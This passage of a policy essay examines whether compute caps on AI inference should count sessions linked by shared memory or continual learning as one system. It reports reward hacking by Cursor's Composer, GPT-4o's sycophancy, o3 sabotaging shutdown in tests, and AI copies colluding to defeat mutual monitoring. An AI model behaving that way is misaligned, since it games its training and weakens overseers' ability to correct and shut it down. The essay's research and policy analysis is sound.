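The improvements in quality were small. Jackson and colleagues also found the feedback so noisy that training needed large batches to make progress. Removing one user's session from a batch of billions of tokens would probably make no visible difference to anyone else. The same is probably true of any one user's ratings among those that helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

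Users' combined influence was easier to see when it caused problems. Cursor originally threw out training examples in which Composer had made an invalid request to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to make invalid requests deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because it received no negative reward for discarded examples. Cursor fixed this by counting the invalid requests as failures.

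In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so code it had not written could not lower the reward. Composer made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor's staff noticed the trend while monitoring the model and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for a model to get away with cheating in real use than in a simulation, because users who want working code will complain. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That condition is the weak point of the argument, because users' ratings favoured flattery in GPT-4o, and people cannot complain about a mistake they have not seen.

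### When a few sessions are enough

Two studies from 2026 tested much smaller updates, in which each session had more influence. Both used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter.

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a service that trains a model while people use it. The service saves each conversation and its reward in a buffer. One chip runs the model while another trains an adapter on random samples from the buffer. The software loads the new adapter without stopping the service, so the model can improve partway through a conversation.

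To test the service, the researchers gave Qwen3-8B complicated rules to follow while a second AI model tried to talk it into breaking them. The second model changed its approach as Qwen3-8B improved. The test used 100 scenarios in five groups of 20, and the researchers saved a checkpoint after each group.

| Method | Success on scenarios still to come | Final success on all scenarios | Loss on earlier scenarios (points) |
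|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | 27.2% | – |
| Earlier examples added to the context | 28.3% | 24.1% | 8.9 |
| Weight updates, best method | 61.2% | 75.2% | 4.2 |

The final scores include scenarios the model had trained on, so the first column is the fairer test of whether learning carries over to new cases. The best method used written feedback on each attempt, much as Kleine Buening and colleagues used a user's follow-up message.

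In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI systems cannot learn whole jobs from written notes alone. He compares this to a line of beginners who each try the saxophone once and leave notes for the next, and says nobody will play well at the first attempt, however good the notes. The CLaaS result fits his view, since weight updates helped and examples in the context did not. But that result comes from one adversarial task, and the studies of shared stores found that notes helped in banking and coding.

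CLaaS also loosens the requirement for fresh data by reusing each conversation for several updates and correcting for the difference between the model version that produced it and the current one. With one of the simpler training methods, performance improved as conversations were kept in the buffer for longer, up to 25 updates, but became unstable beyond that. The best method tolerated 50. One conversation could then affect dozens of versions directly, and also indirectly through the versions it had already changed.

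In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested a very small model (0.6 billion parameters) that learned from its own work every night. The model attempted 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop, and a simulated user reacted in words to each attempt. A judge then decided which attempts were good enough to learn from, and the software trained an adapter on those attempts.

When attempts were judged by the benchmark's own score, the model's result on held-out tasks rose from 13 out of 100 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, its result reached 55 by the seventh day and fell to 27 by the fourteenth. Most of the gains and losses came from how consistently the model completed a purchase, and models whose scores collapsed had largely stopped buying anything.

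Kongsilp also built a separate judge that read only the user's reactions. Its second version scored polite disappointment as approval. One shopper who wanted loafers and got nothing left saying "thank you so much for trying to help me!", and the judge gave this its top score. In three of five trials, the model learned from one to three such failures on the first night, fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered.

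A third version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict. Four of its five models scored 53 to 60 after two weeks, then fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although few of their lessons were failures. Kongsilp does not know why, but these models had learned from only about two attempts a day.

These first nights show how much the size of an update matters. In 20 trials with the three versions of the judge, seven models learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Twelve of the other thirteen ended at 28 or above, and the remaining one never learned anything. A single session can ruin a model that learns from only a handful, but it would have little effect among the billions of tokens in Composer's training. A regulator who wants to know how strongly a weight update links sessions would therefore have to ask how many sessions went into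 it, as well as how quickly it arrived.

A separate customer-service test bears on Cursor's argument about honest users. The simulated customers could not see the company's database, so they often thanked the agent after it had failed. The third version of the judge classified their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the success rate of a model with 1.7 billion parameters fell from 23% to 4%. When the model learned only from real successes, its success rate still fell to 13%. This may be because about three quarters of those successes came from airline tasks, on which it improved while getting worse at the others.

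Kongsilp suggests learning from what users do rather than what they say, because a customer who gives up without buying may still be polite. Cursor's measure of whether an edit stays in the code is an example. Politeness doesn't affect this measure, though a programmer may keep a bad edit without noticing the fault.

### A model that edits its own weights

In all these examples, a training program changes the weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a model make the changes itself. They gave Qwen3.5-27B access to its own weights, its graded answers to maths problems and a way to write and run code. The software blocked gradients, which ordinary training calculates to decide how to adjust each weight, so the model had to work out what was wrong, write new values and test them.

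The main experiment had eight sessions of this kind. The software tested each edit on problems the model could not use, and the model then decided whether to submit it. The model submitted an edit in three sessions and withdrew in five. The best edit improved its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, to 63.8%, on 490 problems it had not seen. This edit raised one setting by 0.5 in many of the model's layers, after which fewer answers ran out of space.

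The researchers also damaged a copy of the model by overwriting eight rows of one weight matrix with random numbers, which left it unable to solve anything. The undamaged model, which was told only that some values were corrupt, found the matrix and limited its extreme values. This raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Smaller models of the same family either made no edit or made themselves useless.

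Every session started from the original weights, so successive edits did not build on one another. The model learned from maths problems rather than from users, so the experiment did not link anyone's sessions. The same method could link users' sessions if a company gave the model their conversations instead.

The study matters more for enforcement, because schemes like that of Scher and colleagues rely on inspectors to tell training from ordinary use. Fan and colleagues' method runs the model forwards, just as it runs when serving customers, and each of the sessions behind the largest gains took a few hours on one chip. An inspector who looked only for the usual signs of training would miss the change, though comparing the weights before and after would reveal it.

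### What the leading laboratories deploy

The largest AI companies don't seem to update their main models this way yet. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, from early 2026, describes the weights of the most advanced models as frozen after deployment. In August, Patel still described continual learning, his term for models that keep learning on the job, as something in the future. As of December 2026, none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appears to have announced updates every few hours.

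This evidence is indirect, and an unchanged product name does not show that the model is unchanged, since OpenAI repeatedly updated GPT-4o without renaming it. Outsiders might find it hard to distinguish a company that released a slightly different checkpoint each night from one that had changed nothing.

One technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. Google Research's Titans design is meant to avoid this by adding a small memory module whose weights update during use, while the main model stays frozen. Sessions would remain independent if each started with a fresh module, because the module's changes would disappear when the session ended, but a module that served many people would link their sessions.

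It is also unclear whether Cursor's own update cycle continues. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot (Cursor, *Composer 2.5*). In July SpaceX's AI division released Grok 4.5, the first model it had trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). By early November Cursor's website was promoting Grok 4.7, and users may now be getting a model that changes less often.

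Even at its height, the Tab service was probably too small for an inference cap to matter. Its 400 million requests a day come to about 4,600 a second. If each request required the hypothetical model with 10^11 active parameters to process 5,000 tokens, the service would use 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about a twentieth of Aguirre's limit. Tab's real model is probably much smaller. A cap would probably matter for a chatbot with a billion users that used the same method.

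### Weights for one customer or for everyone

A weight update links only the sessions that supply its training data with the sessions that use the updated model. Companies can keep both sets of sessions within one account, as they do with user memory.

| Whose sessions change the weights | Who uses the new weights | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One user's | That user | Kongsilp's overnight training |
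| One organisation's | That organisation | A company's own version of a model |
| Many users' | Everyone who uses the model | Cursor's Tab and Composer |

Businesses are already adopting the middle option, though usually with slower updates than Cursor's. *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models* (Dotson, 2026) reported in November that Microsoft's Foundry platform lets customers apply reinforcement learning to supported models with their own data. Experts at the customer's company can also rate what its agents do, and the ratings are used in later improvements. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters trains an open model further on its own material. Cursor was also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations.

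Giving each individual a separate set of weights would be much more expensive. To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic for one user. If thousands of sessions use the same weights, the chip can fetch them once and calculate a token for every session. Patel estimates that DeepSeek V3 runs most efficiently with more than 2,400 sessions at a time, and that one person using a full set of weights alone might need over 100 times as much compute for the same work. A large company's employees and agents can run that many sessions at once, but most people can't do so on their own.

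Adapters avoid much of this cost, because many small adapters can share one copy of the main weights. But they may not be able to hold everything a customer wants the model to learn. Thomson Reuters tried simple LoRA training first and found that the model improved at the chosen tasks but got worse at others.

Under an inference cap, weights specific to one customer are about as harmless as memory specific to one customer. 2,400 sessions running at 10^13 FLOP/s each use 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1/4,000 of the limit.

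The boundary disappears if the AI company merges what separate versions have learned into the common model. Patel expects merging to be harder than updating one customer's weights but thinks researchers will eventually manage it. After a merge, every user would depend on every contributing customer, even if each customer's data had stayed in its own account.

### How the averaging period changes the result

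As with monthly retraining, an update that arrives mid-session can put Aguirre's Inference Compute Rate far over the cap for an instant. A fast update is usually smaller, so averaging over a much shorter period can bring the rate back under the cap. The figures below are invented, but the amount of data is similar to that in one of Composer's cycles.

Suppose an update trains a model with 10^11 active parameters on 2 × 10^9 tokens from its users' sessions. Producing each token took about 2 × 10^11 FLOP, so producing all of them took about 4 × 10^20 FLOP. Training on them takes about three times as much, or 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, because the software runs the model forwards and then works backwards to find how each weight should change. The total is about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP.

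Suppose the company installs the update during a long agent run. The agent produces one output with the old weights and the next, a second later, with the new ones, so all 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP enter the causal graph within that second.

| Averaging period | Average rate (FLOP/s) | Compared with the cap of 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.6 × 10^21 | 16 times |
| 16 seconds | 10^20 | Equal |
| 1 minute | 2.7 × 10^19 | About a quarter |
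| 1 hour | 4.4 × 10^17 | About 1/225 |
| 5 hours | 8.9 × 10^16 | About 1/1,100 |

The same update is illegal if its compute is averaged over one second, but negligible if averaged over five hours. The session's own computation, at 10^13 FLOP/s, hardly affects any of these figures. Under the lower ceiling in *A Narrow Path*, the averaging period would have to be at least 160 seconds for the update to be legal.

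The one-second figure is misleading because the computation took place over the previous five hours, and no chip ran faster when the update arrived. Every other session that switched to the new weights at that moment would also appear to break the cap, because the same 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP would count towards each one. A quarter of that total would already have counted once, towards the sessions in which users had produced the tokens.

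These updates fit more easily under the training cap. Updating every five hours for a year would add about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP to the model's total, or 0.3% of the limit, unless the regulator also counts all the traffic that could have influenced the choice of training data.

The shortest workable averaging period depends on the size of the update. If the company used a thousand times as many tokens, the average would fall to the cap only after about four and a half hours. A regulator could allow for this by averaging over five hours. But a company could then run a group of closely linked agents at ten times the cap for half an hour, which the cap exists to prevent, and leave the chips idle for the other four and a half hours. It would report an average of exactly 10^20 FLOP/s.

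## Do links make many sessions one system?

Before a regulator can average a rate, it has to decide whose compute goes into the total. Nobody seems to have published a full argument for adding up the compute of linked sessions, but Aguirre's definitions suggest one:

1. An inference cap limits how much computing one system can do per second.
2. Computations belong to one system if they can contribute to the same outputs.
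3. User memory, shared stores and learning from users let one session's computation contribute to another session's outputs.
4. Therefore, a regulator must add together the compute of linked sessions.

If the argument is right, a store that all 30 million sessions of the hypothetical service could read and write would put the service at three times the cap, but each step of the argument is open to question.

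### What the cap applies to

In chapter 8 of Keep the Future Human, Aguirre first applies the limit to an AI system made of connected networks and other software, as the argument does. In the legal provision, however, he applies it to the "compute rate of AI model outputs".

The two versions can give different results when information flows in only one direction. Suppose ten million sessions send their findings to one coordinating session and never read anything back. If the coordinator reads all the reports as they come in, its outputs depend on the work of every session, so its rate averages about 10^20 FLOP/s, which is the limit. A session that only sends reports doesn't depend on the others and stays at 10^13 FLOP/s. If the cap applies to outputs, only the coordinator reaches the limit, and it could comply by reading fewer reports. If the cap applies to systems, all ten million sessions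 count as one system with the coordinator, and the operator may have to run fewer of them.

When every session keeps reading what the others write, the two versions give the same total. In both cases the regulator needs to know which computations contribute to which outputs.

### Contributing to the same outputs

A rule that treated all computations that can contribute to the same outputs as one system would be far too broad. It would make rival companies' chatbots a single system, because each can search the web and find text that another helped to write.

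The rule would give equally odd results for people. If a historian donates her notes to a library and another historian, who has never met her, relies on them for a chapter of his book, the rule would count the two as one historian, along with everyone else whose work is on the library's shelves.

Aguirre could reply that his method traces only digital computation and stops where a person has significantly changed the material. That would exempt the historians and much of the web, but only because people are involved. It doesn't explain why contributing to the same output should make two things one system. If AI agents left unedited notes in a public archive, the rule would still treat all the agents that could consult the archive as one system, even if they rarely did.

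Aguirre's accounting doesn't need this step. He uses the causal graph to work out how much computing went into an output, much as an environmental agency might work out the emissions behind a loaf of bread. The fuel burned by the farmer's tractor counts towards the loaf's emissions, but that doesn't make the tractor part of the bakery. Causal graphs also overlap, since the same training run belongs to the graph of every output the model produces. A regulator dividing a country's AI into systems presumably wants to count each chip's work in only one of them.

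#### Strong and weak contributions

A defender of the argument could say that only strong contributions make computations part of one system, and links do differ in strength. Suppose a developer splits one large model between two chips, and the first chip passes on 10,000 intermediate numbers of two bytes each for every token. At 50 tokens a second, that is a million bytes a second. A session that reads 2,000 tokens an hour from a shared store receives about 4,500 bytes an hour, or 1.25 bytes a second. The link between the chips carries 800,000 times as much.

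Counting bytes exaggerates the difference, because most of the intermediate numbers are useful only for the next step of the calculation, whereas a single sentence in a store can contain a password. Still, the comparison shows that most linked sessions are far less closely connected than two chips running one model.

Requiring strong links creates two new problems. Aguirre wants the definition of prohibited AI to be as crisp as possible so that governments can verify and enforce it, and judging a link's strength is much less crisp than reading a meter. Links also form chains. Session A may strongly affect B, and B may strongly affect C, while A hardly affects C. If the regulator puts all three in one group, it counts A and C together even though they barely affect each other. If it separates A from C, it has to decide which of them B belongs with.

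### Affecting a session and working with it

Memory and learning do let sessions contribute to one another, but they can do so in very different ways. In the earlier broadband example, one customer's session produced a fix that helped the next customer, but the two sessions never worked on anything together. The first session would have gone the same way without a second customer.

Unlike the two broadband customers, ten agents writing one program each choose what to do next based on what the others have done, and the program depends on all their work. The argument does not distinguish between the two cases.

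Strangers' sessions added little to one another in the ShareMem and banking tests described earlier. But sessions don't have to cooperate on purpose to become more capable together. Scientists in competing laboratories read each other's papers, and their field advances faster than it would if they worked in secret. Similarly, agents working for rival companies could search for a new material much faster if they all used a shared record of failed experiments. A speed limit is supposed to restrain what a group can achieve in a given time, whatever its members intend.

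Some safety researchers already group sessions this way when considering how AIs might collude. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* suggests that it can sometimes make sense to treat all the contexts that use one memory as a "single AI", since they have the same knowledge and can more easily share plans. Shared memory is especially important when the weights stay fixed, because it is then the main, and perhaps the only, place where an AI's plans can develop over time. The risk of collusion is a good reason to monitor what agents write in a shared store, but a weaker reason to add up the compute of all the sessions that read it, since two sessions can collude even at very low speed.

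### How cautious the count should be

Even if the argument fails for weak links, a regulator might count them as a precaution. In a footnote, Aguirre recommends a precautionary principle for deciding where to stop developing AI. It is very hard to go back once a company has deployed a system and others have matched its abilities, and a company that has spent heavily on a system will be under great pressure to use it. If the risks are as serious as he believes, wrongly adding two independent sessions together is a much smaller mistake than failing to identify a dangerous group of sessions.

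Companies would also have an incentive to understate the links between their sessions. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) warns that developers facing limits on training compute could claim to have spread the compute across several models, or that much of it contributed little to the finished system. Companies facing an inference cap could similarly claim that their sessions are separate or that the links are too weak to matter. It makes sense to put the burden of proof on the company because it would know far more about its software than the regulator would.

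This works only if a company can meet the burden of proof. If the regulator accepts good evidence that sessions are independent, a popular service has a reason to keep its customers' records apart. If no evidence is ever good enough, the service breaks the cap whether or not it isolates its customers, so it gains nothing by isolating them.

### Copies that pool what they learn

Patel makes the strongest case for adding sessions together, although he was writing about how soon AI will transform the economy, not about compute caps. In a June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he says people are useful mainly because they improve with practice. He argues that copies of one AI model could each learn a different job and then combine what they had learned, whereas an accountant cannot acquire a surgeon's thirty years of experience. A single AI could in this way learn every job in the economy.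 Patel thinks such an AI "might functionally become a superintelligence quite rapidly", even if nobody improved its algorithms any further.

If that happened, a regulator who measured sessions one at a time would miss it, because each agent would run at an ordinary speed and do ordinary work, and the danger would come from the combination. Preventing superintelligence is the main purpose of Aguirre's caps, so it would be strange if they didn't cover this route.

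#### What the training cap would catch

The training cap might apply first, at least with present methods. If the hypothetical service trained its model on everything its 30 million sessions produced, the training would use 9 × 10^20 FLOP/s, because training on text takes about three times as much compute as producing it. If the model had already used 10^26 of the permitted 10^27 FLOP, it would reach the training cap in about 12 days. The company could train on a small selection of the text instead, but then most sessions would add little to what the model learned.

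A more efficient learner could stay under the training cap for much longer. In a reply to Patel's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a human brain does perhaps 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a lifetime. Aguirre's training cap would allow about 3,300 such lifetimes. Greenblatt points out that an AI that learned as well as the best people, with as little compute, would quickly become vastly superhuman on existing hardware. He also warns that learning this much from each example may need a great deal of compute, which would slow the rise Patel describes.

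#### Whether more copies keep helping

Patel himself later gave a reason to expect less from very large groups. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) imagines a company deploying AI consultants. The first thousand each learn a lot, and the next thousand learn less that is new. With a million deployed, the last one is unlikely to see anything important that the others have missed. He suspects the benefit follows a power law in the number of copies.

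Suppose, for illustration, that a group's pooled knowledge grows with the number of agents raised to the power 0.3, so that ten times as many agents know about twice as much. A group of ten million would then know about 16 times as much as a group of a thousand, but have 10,000 times as much compute. Adding up compute to apply a cap would therefore greatly exaggerate the difference in what the two groups know.

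The hypothetical service could also comply with the cap by dividing its store into four, each used by 7.5 million sessions running at a combined 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Under the same power law, each store would be about two-thirds as useful as the original. That is a relatively small loss for customers, but also for anyone with a dangerous use for the stores. Four separate groups that each have two-thirds of the knowledge are not obviously much safer than one group that has all of it.

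Consulting is probably a poor guide to the work that worries people most, because returns may fall more slowly when agents are looking for something rare. Suppose each agent has a one-in-a-million chance per day of finding a serious flaw in widely used software. A thousand agents would find about one flaw every three years, while ten million would find about ten a day, and a shared store would give every agent all of them. The benefit grows in proportion to the number of agents until they start to run out of flaws.

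In December 2025 Patel expected rival laboratories to copy each other's advances in continual learning before any of them gained a runaway lead. By August 2026, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he predicted that the advantages of being ahead would accelerate, because the best model would attract the most demanding work and improve by doing it. If he is right, popularity would make a model more capable, which doesn't happen when a model's weights are fixed. The case for counting a service's sessions together would then be considerably stronger than it is today.

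Much would still depend on how often the copies combined their knowledge. Patel describes researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion that specialised agents might do jobs, then bring what they had learned back to a "hive mind" model, which would learn from them in batches. As with periodic retraining, the agents could not share discoveries through the weights between batches.

#### The limits of passing notes

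Most AI sessions today are linked by notes, if at all, and Patel doubts that notes can do what he expects of pooled learning. In an earlier version of the saxophone comparison, from his June 2025 essay, a teacher writes notes on each beginner's attempt for the next beginner to read.

Patel has seen notes fall short with software too. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, condenses long sessions into summaries. He found that it would often undo an improvement they had worked hard on together, because the summary had left out the reason for it. That loss occurred within one person's project, and a note written for millions of strangers would probably leave out even more.

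In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, disputes the saxophone example. He argues that an AI can read hundreds of thousands of words of notes at once, look up far more, and build tools for later sessions. The teacher can also send in the same student, in the same state of mind, as many times as necessary. Mowshowitz is confident that, with enough attempts and the right equipment, he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly.

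The earlier experiments support each of them to some extent, but Patel chose a skill unusually hard to put into words. A flaw in a bank's software may take one sentence to describe, and an agent that reads the sentence can use the flaw immediately. A shared store therefore links sessions strongly when they are looking for facts but only weakly when they need practice.

### Counting agents by their goals

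Lawyers face a similar counting problem when an AI causes harm. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a person who lets an AI agent speed up a home network. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. One of them then uses a defence contractor's network without permission. It is unclear which AI did it, or even how many AIs there were.

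Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which means finding the human responsible for what an AI did, from "thick" identification, which means dividing AIs into agents that each have a stable and coherent set of goals. They think the law will need both because people cannot monitor everything their agents do, and the law must therefore sometimes deter the agents directly. A penalty deters an agent only if it obstructs one of the agent's goals.

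They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna has no effect on Betty, and the law has to treat them as two agents. But suppose each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to Betty's crimes and take the punishment while Betty carries on, so the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

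The twins could talk to each other just as much in either version, so by this standard communication does not settle whether two sessions are one agent. A language app's ten million tutoring sessions might share a file of teaching tips, but they are ten million agents if each session's only goal is to help its own student. Two sessions that have never communicated could be one agent if they share a goal that is met equally well whichever of them succeeds.

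Some evidence suggests that models can treat their copies in this way. Arbel and colleagues cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down the machine instead of the model. Models that already resisted did so more when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models care about what happens to their copies. The inference is reasonable but uncertain, because small changes in wording can affect a model's behaviour for many reasons.

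Links still matter in their account, because a shared memory may be part of what holds a set of goals together. They borrow the philosopher John Locke's idea that mental states belong to one thinker if they are disposed to interact in the right way. A group of agents that keeps its plans in a common file could count as one thinker on this view, even if the company replaced every agent each night.

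A regulator would find goals much harder to check than links. Whether two copies behave alike doesn't settle whether they share a goal, and nobody can yet read goals reliably from a model's weights. To check links, the regulator could inspect a log of which sessions read which files.

### The Pando problem

Pando is a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trees in Utah that grow from a single root system. By some estimates they form the largest organism on Earth, yet cutting down one tree leaves the others standing.

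In *The Pando Problem*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit (2025) argues that AI is similar, in that individuals exist at several levels at once. An individual can be a single conversation, all the conversations that run on the same weights together, or a series of models that keeps its name and personality through many updates. A personality might also move to a different model if a developer trained that model on enough examples of it.

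Kulveit suggests that, at the largest scale, AIs from different companies might act as a loose collective without exchanging messages. Because their training is similar, each could expect the others to behave as it does, and act on that expectation.

The choice of level can change a practical conclusion. Kulveit asks readers to hold a toothpick in each hand and make their hands fence. Staging a fight is easy, but a real one is almost impossible because the same brain controls both hands. A safety scheme that relies on one AI to catch another's mistakes could fail in the same way if the two behave as a single agent.

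On this account, there is no single correct answer to whether linked sessions are one system. Kulveit advises researchers to check whether their conclusions hold under different assumptions about what the individual is. Under an inference cap, whether a service complies depends on that assumption. The hypothetical service is legal if the individual is a session or an account, but at three times the limit if the individual is everything that runs on the same weights. The law would have to specify a level, and a sensible choice depends on the law's purpose.

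Whether Pando counts as one plant can depend on the purpose of the grouping. Someone fighting a disease that spreads through roots would treat the grove as one plant. They would include an unrelated aspen joined to Pando's roots, because the disease could reach it, and leave out a cutting from Pando growing a hundred miles away, which has the same genes but is safe. A botanist studying inheritance would include the cutting and leave out the unrelated aspen. In this comparison, the weights are the genes and the links are the roots. An inference cap is more like the fight against the disease, because what matters for a cap is what passes between sessions.

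Counting systems by their links would miss AIs that coordinate without communicating, which Kulveit fears could happen. That danger is real, but a speed limit is a poor way to address it, because copies that do not communicate cannot pool their discoveries.

### A unit for liability and a unit for compute

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) defend a similar flexibility in the law. They reject the search for one essential definition of a person and treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies grant to solve practical problems. Societies can divide up this bundle differently for different purposes. An AI could then count as one unit when it signs a contract and as part of a larger unit when a regulator measures its compute.

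Liability and an inference cap have different purposes. Liability works mainly by threatening a penalty after something has gone wrong, so it has to apply to whatever has the goals. A cap applies before any harm occurs, to agents with good goals as well as bad ones. The unit held liable and the unit capped therefore differ in some cases.

| Case | One agent, judged by goals? | One system, judged by strong links? |
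|---|---|---|
| Strangers' chats, each with its own memory | Probably not | No |
| Seventeen copies that repair one network and share their results | Probably | Yes |
| Rival companies' agents that learn from one store as they work | No | Yes |
| Copies with the same hidden aim and no links | Possibly | No |

The rival companies' agents show why a cap should not group agents the way liability does. If one of them commits fraud, punishing its competitors would be pointless, and they might even benefit from seeing it punished. But each agent can build on what the others find, so together they may solve problems far faster than any one company's agents could. The reverse is true of unlinked copies with the same hidden aim, because punishing one would achieve little if the rest carried on, but the copies do not make each other any faster.

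Arbel and colleagues' solution would create the same mismatch. They want the law to recognise "algorithmic corporations", or A-corps, which people would own and AIs would run. Each A-corp would hold its own property, including compute. The AIs in charge would have good reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, since others might waste or steal its property. Courts could then penalise the A-corp without working out which AIs belonged together.

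A-corps would be convenient for reporting compute, because each would have a registered owner. But an inference cap on each A-corp could count independent sessions together and connected ones separately. One A-corp could reach the limit by selling ten million independent chats. A developer could also run a single research project at twice the cap by dividing it among 20 A-corps that share every discovery with each other. Each would run at 10^19 FLOP/s, a tenth of the cap.

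## Where the line could be drawn

A rule based on links instead of ownership would count those 20 A-corps as one system, because each can use whatever the others discover. Its drafters would still have to decide which links count, and they could choose from at least six tests.

| Test | Two sessions count together if |
|---|---|
| Any path | A computation in one could have changed an output of the other, and the company cannot show otherwise |
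| No human change | Such a path exists, and no person significantly changed the material on the way |
| Customer boundary | Information passes from one customer's session to another customer's |
| Delay | Information from one can reach the other within a set time, such as a day |
| Capacity | Information from other sessions enters one of them faster than a set rate, such as one bit per second |
| Common task | They work on the same job, and each uses the other's results to decide what to do next |

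Aguirre's definitions combine the first two tests, and US rules on computing clusters have used the capacity test. Nobody seems to have proposed the other three for an inference cap.

Under all six, the regulator would add up the compute a linked group uses at the same time and compare it with the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s. In the earlier hypothetical service, 30 million sessions run at once at 10^13 FLOP/s each, so a linked group reaches the cap at ten million sessions.

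### Following every path

Without an exception for human work, the any-path test would exclude almost nothing. If a reporter asks a chatbot for facts and then writes a story, that chat could affect every session whose user has read the story.

Even inside the machines, the test counts rounding errors in a shared batch, the response times of a shared cache and anything a search tool can find online. Its advantage is that a company can't avoid it by relabelling its sessions. The company would have to isolate them, for example by removing web search and splitting the service into four groups on separate hardware. Customers would lose a useful tool, even though it had not made any session faster. To confirm the isolation, an inspector would need a full description of the software and the network, and would have to repeat the check whenever either changed.

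Aguirre's human cut-off removes the reporter's story and much of the web. It would also be expensive to abuse on a large scale. If ten million agents each write a note every hour, and a person needs two minutes to rewrite one, the company would need a million editors working eight hours a day.

But the company could rewrite only the most useful notes. Software could pick a thousand each day for five editors to rewrite, and all ten million agents could then read the rewritten notes without any of their sessions counting as linked.

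The human-change test also depends on who wrote the words, when what matters is the information in them. If an editor replaced every word of a note about a flaw in a bank's software, agents that read the new version could still exploit the flaw. Checking for significant changes would require every draft and a record of who typed what, and an editor could still paste in a rewrite from another chatbot.

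### Stopping at the customer

The customer-boundary test is easier to check. The inspector needs a list of accounts and their owners, and the access rules for each store. The test covers any store or weight update that serves all customers, but not one person's memory or one company's private store.

The test's main gap is that it doesn't count links within a single account, even if a large customer has ten million agents there that share notes all day and use 10^20 FLOP/s. The test can also include too much, because chains of emails between personal agents could eventually join most of a service's users into one group.

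An operator could avoid the test by selling through a reseller, which would make ten million users look like one customer. US export controls have a similar problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, restricts the supply of advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in certain countries, including China. Data centres must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers, so a Chinese company cannot escape the rule by buying through a foreign subsidiary.

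Tracing ownership would have the opposite effect under a customer-boundary test. Suppose a conglomerate has 20 subsidiaries, each running a million agents, and all the agents share one store. Together they use 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, twice the cap. If each subsidiary is a separate customer, the links cross customer boundaries and the regulator counts all 20 million agents together. If the parent company is the customer, no link crosses a boundary, so none of them count. A regulator would need to treat both a reseller's users and a conglomerate's subsidiaries as separate customers.

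The export rule also shows how quickly lawyers may advise operators to restructure. On the day the rule took effect, the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recommended that companies with several sites consider separating the computing that serves affected customers from their other computing. Under an inference cap, lawyers would presumably tell AI companies to keep their customers' sessions apart, which is what a regulator would want.

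Commercial pressure may push the other way. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel expects AI companies to subsidise businesses that let models learn from their sessions, particularly from difficult and valuable work. He thinks AI companies may also withhold their best models from businesses that refuse. An AI company near the cap would then have to weigh the benefits of pooling its customers' experience against the number of sessions it could run at once.

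### How long information takes

With a limit of one day, the delay test covers a store that agents can search within seconds and a model that learns from its users every five hours, but not a model that its developer retrains once a quarter. An inspector would need records of when sessions wrote each piece of information, when other sessions could first read it and when each checkpoint entered service.

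The age of each piece of information has to be counted from when a session produces it. Otherwise a company could train a new version mostly on last year's conversations, add some from the past hour and describe the whole data set as old.

The easiest way for a company to avoid the test would be to hold every note for 25 hours before other sessions could read it. A regulator might not mind, because the delay does some of what a speed limit is meant to do. Suppose a research problem requires ten handovers, in which one agent builds on another's result. The handovers would add less than a minute in total if notes became available within five seconds, but more than ten days if the company held each note for 25 hours.

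Waiting has much less effect on a search in which each discovery is useful by itself. In the earlier example, ten million agents find about ten serious software flaws a day. With a 25-hour wait, every agent still learns about all ten, just a day later. A delay test would therefore be less useful to a regulator worried mainly about cyberattacks than to one worried about AI systems doing research on AI.

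The test also counts fast links that hardly matter, such as a file of tips for language tutors. And the limit is somewhat arbitrary. Cursor's five-hour updates fall within a limit of one day but not one hour. Basing the limit on how long sessions last would at least give the regulator a reason for its choice.

### How much information gets through

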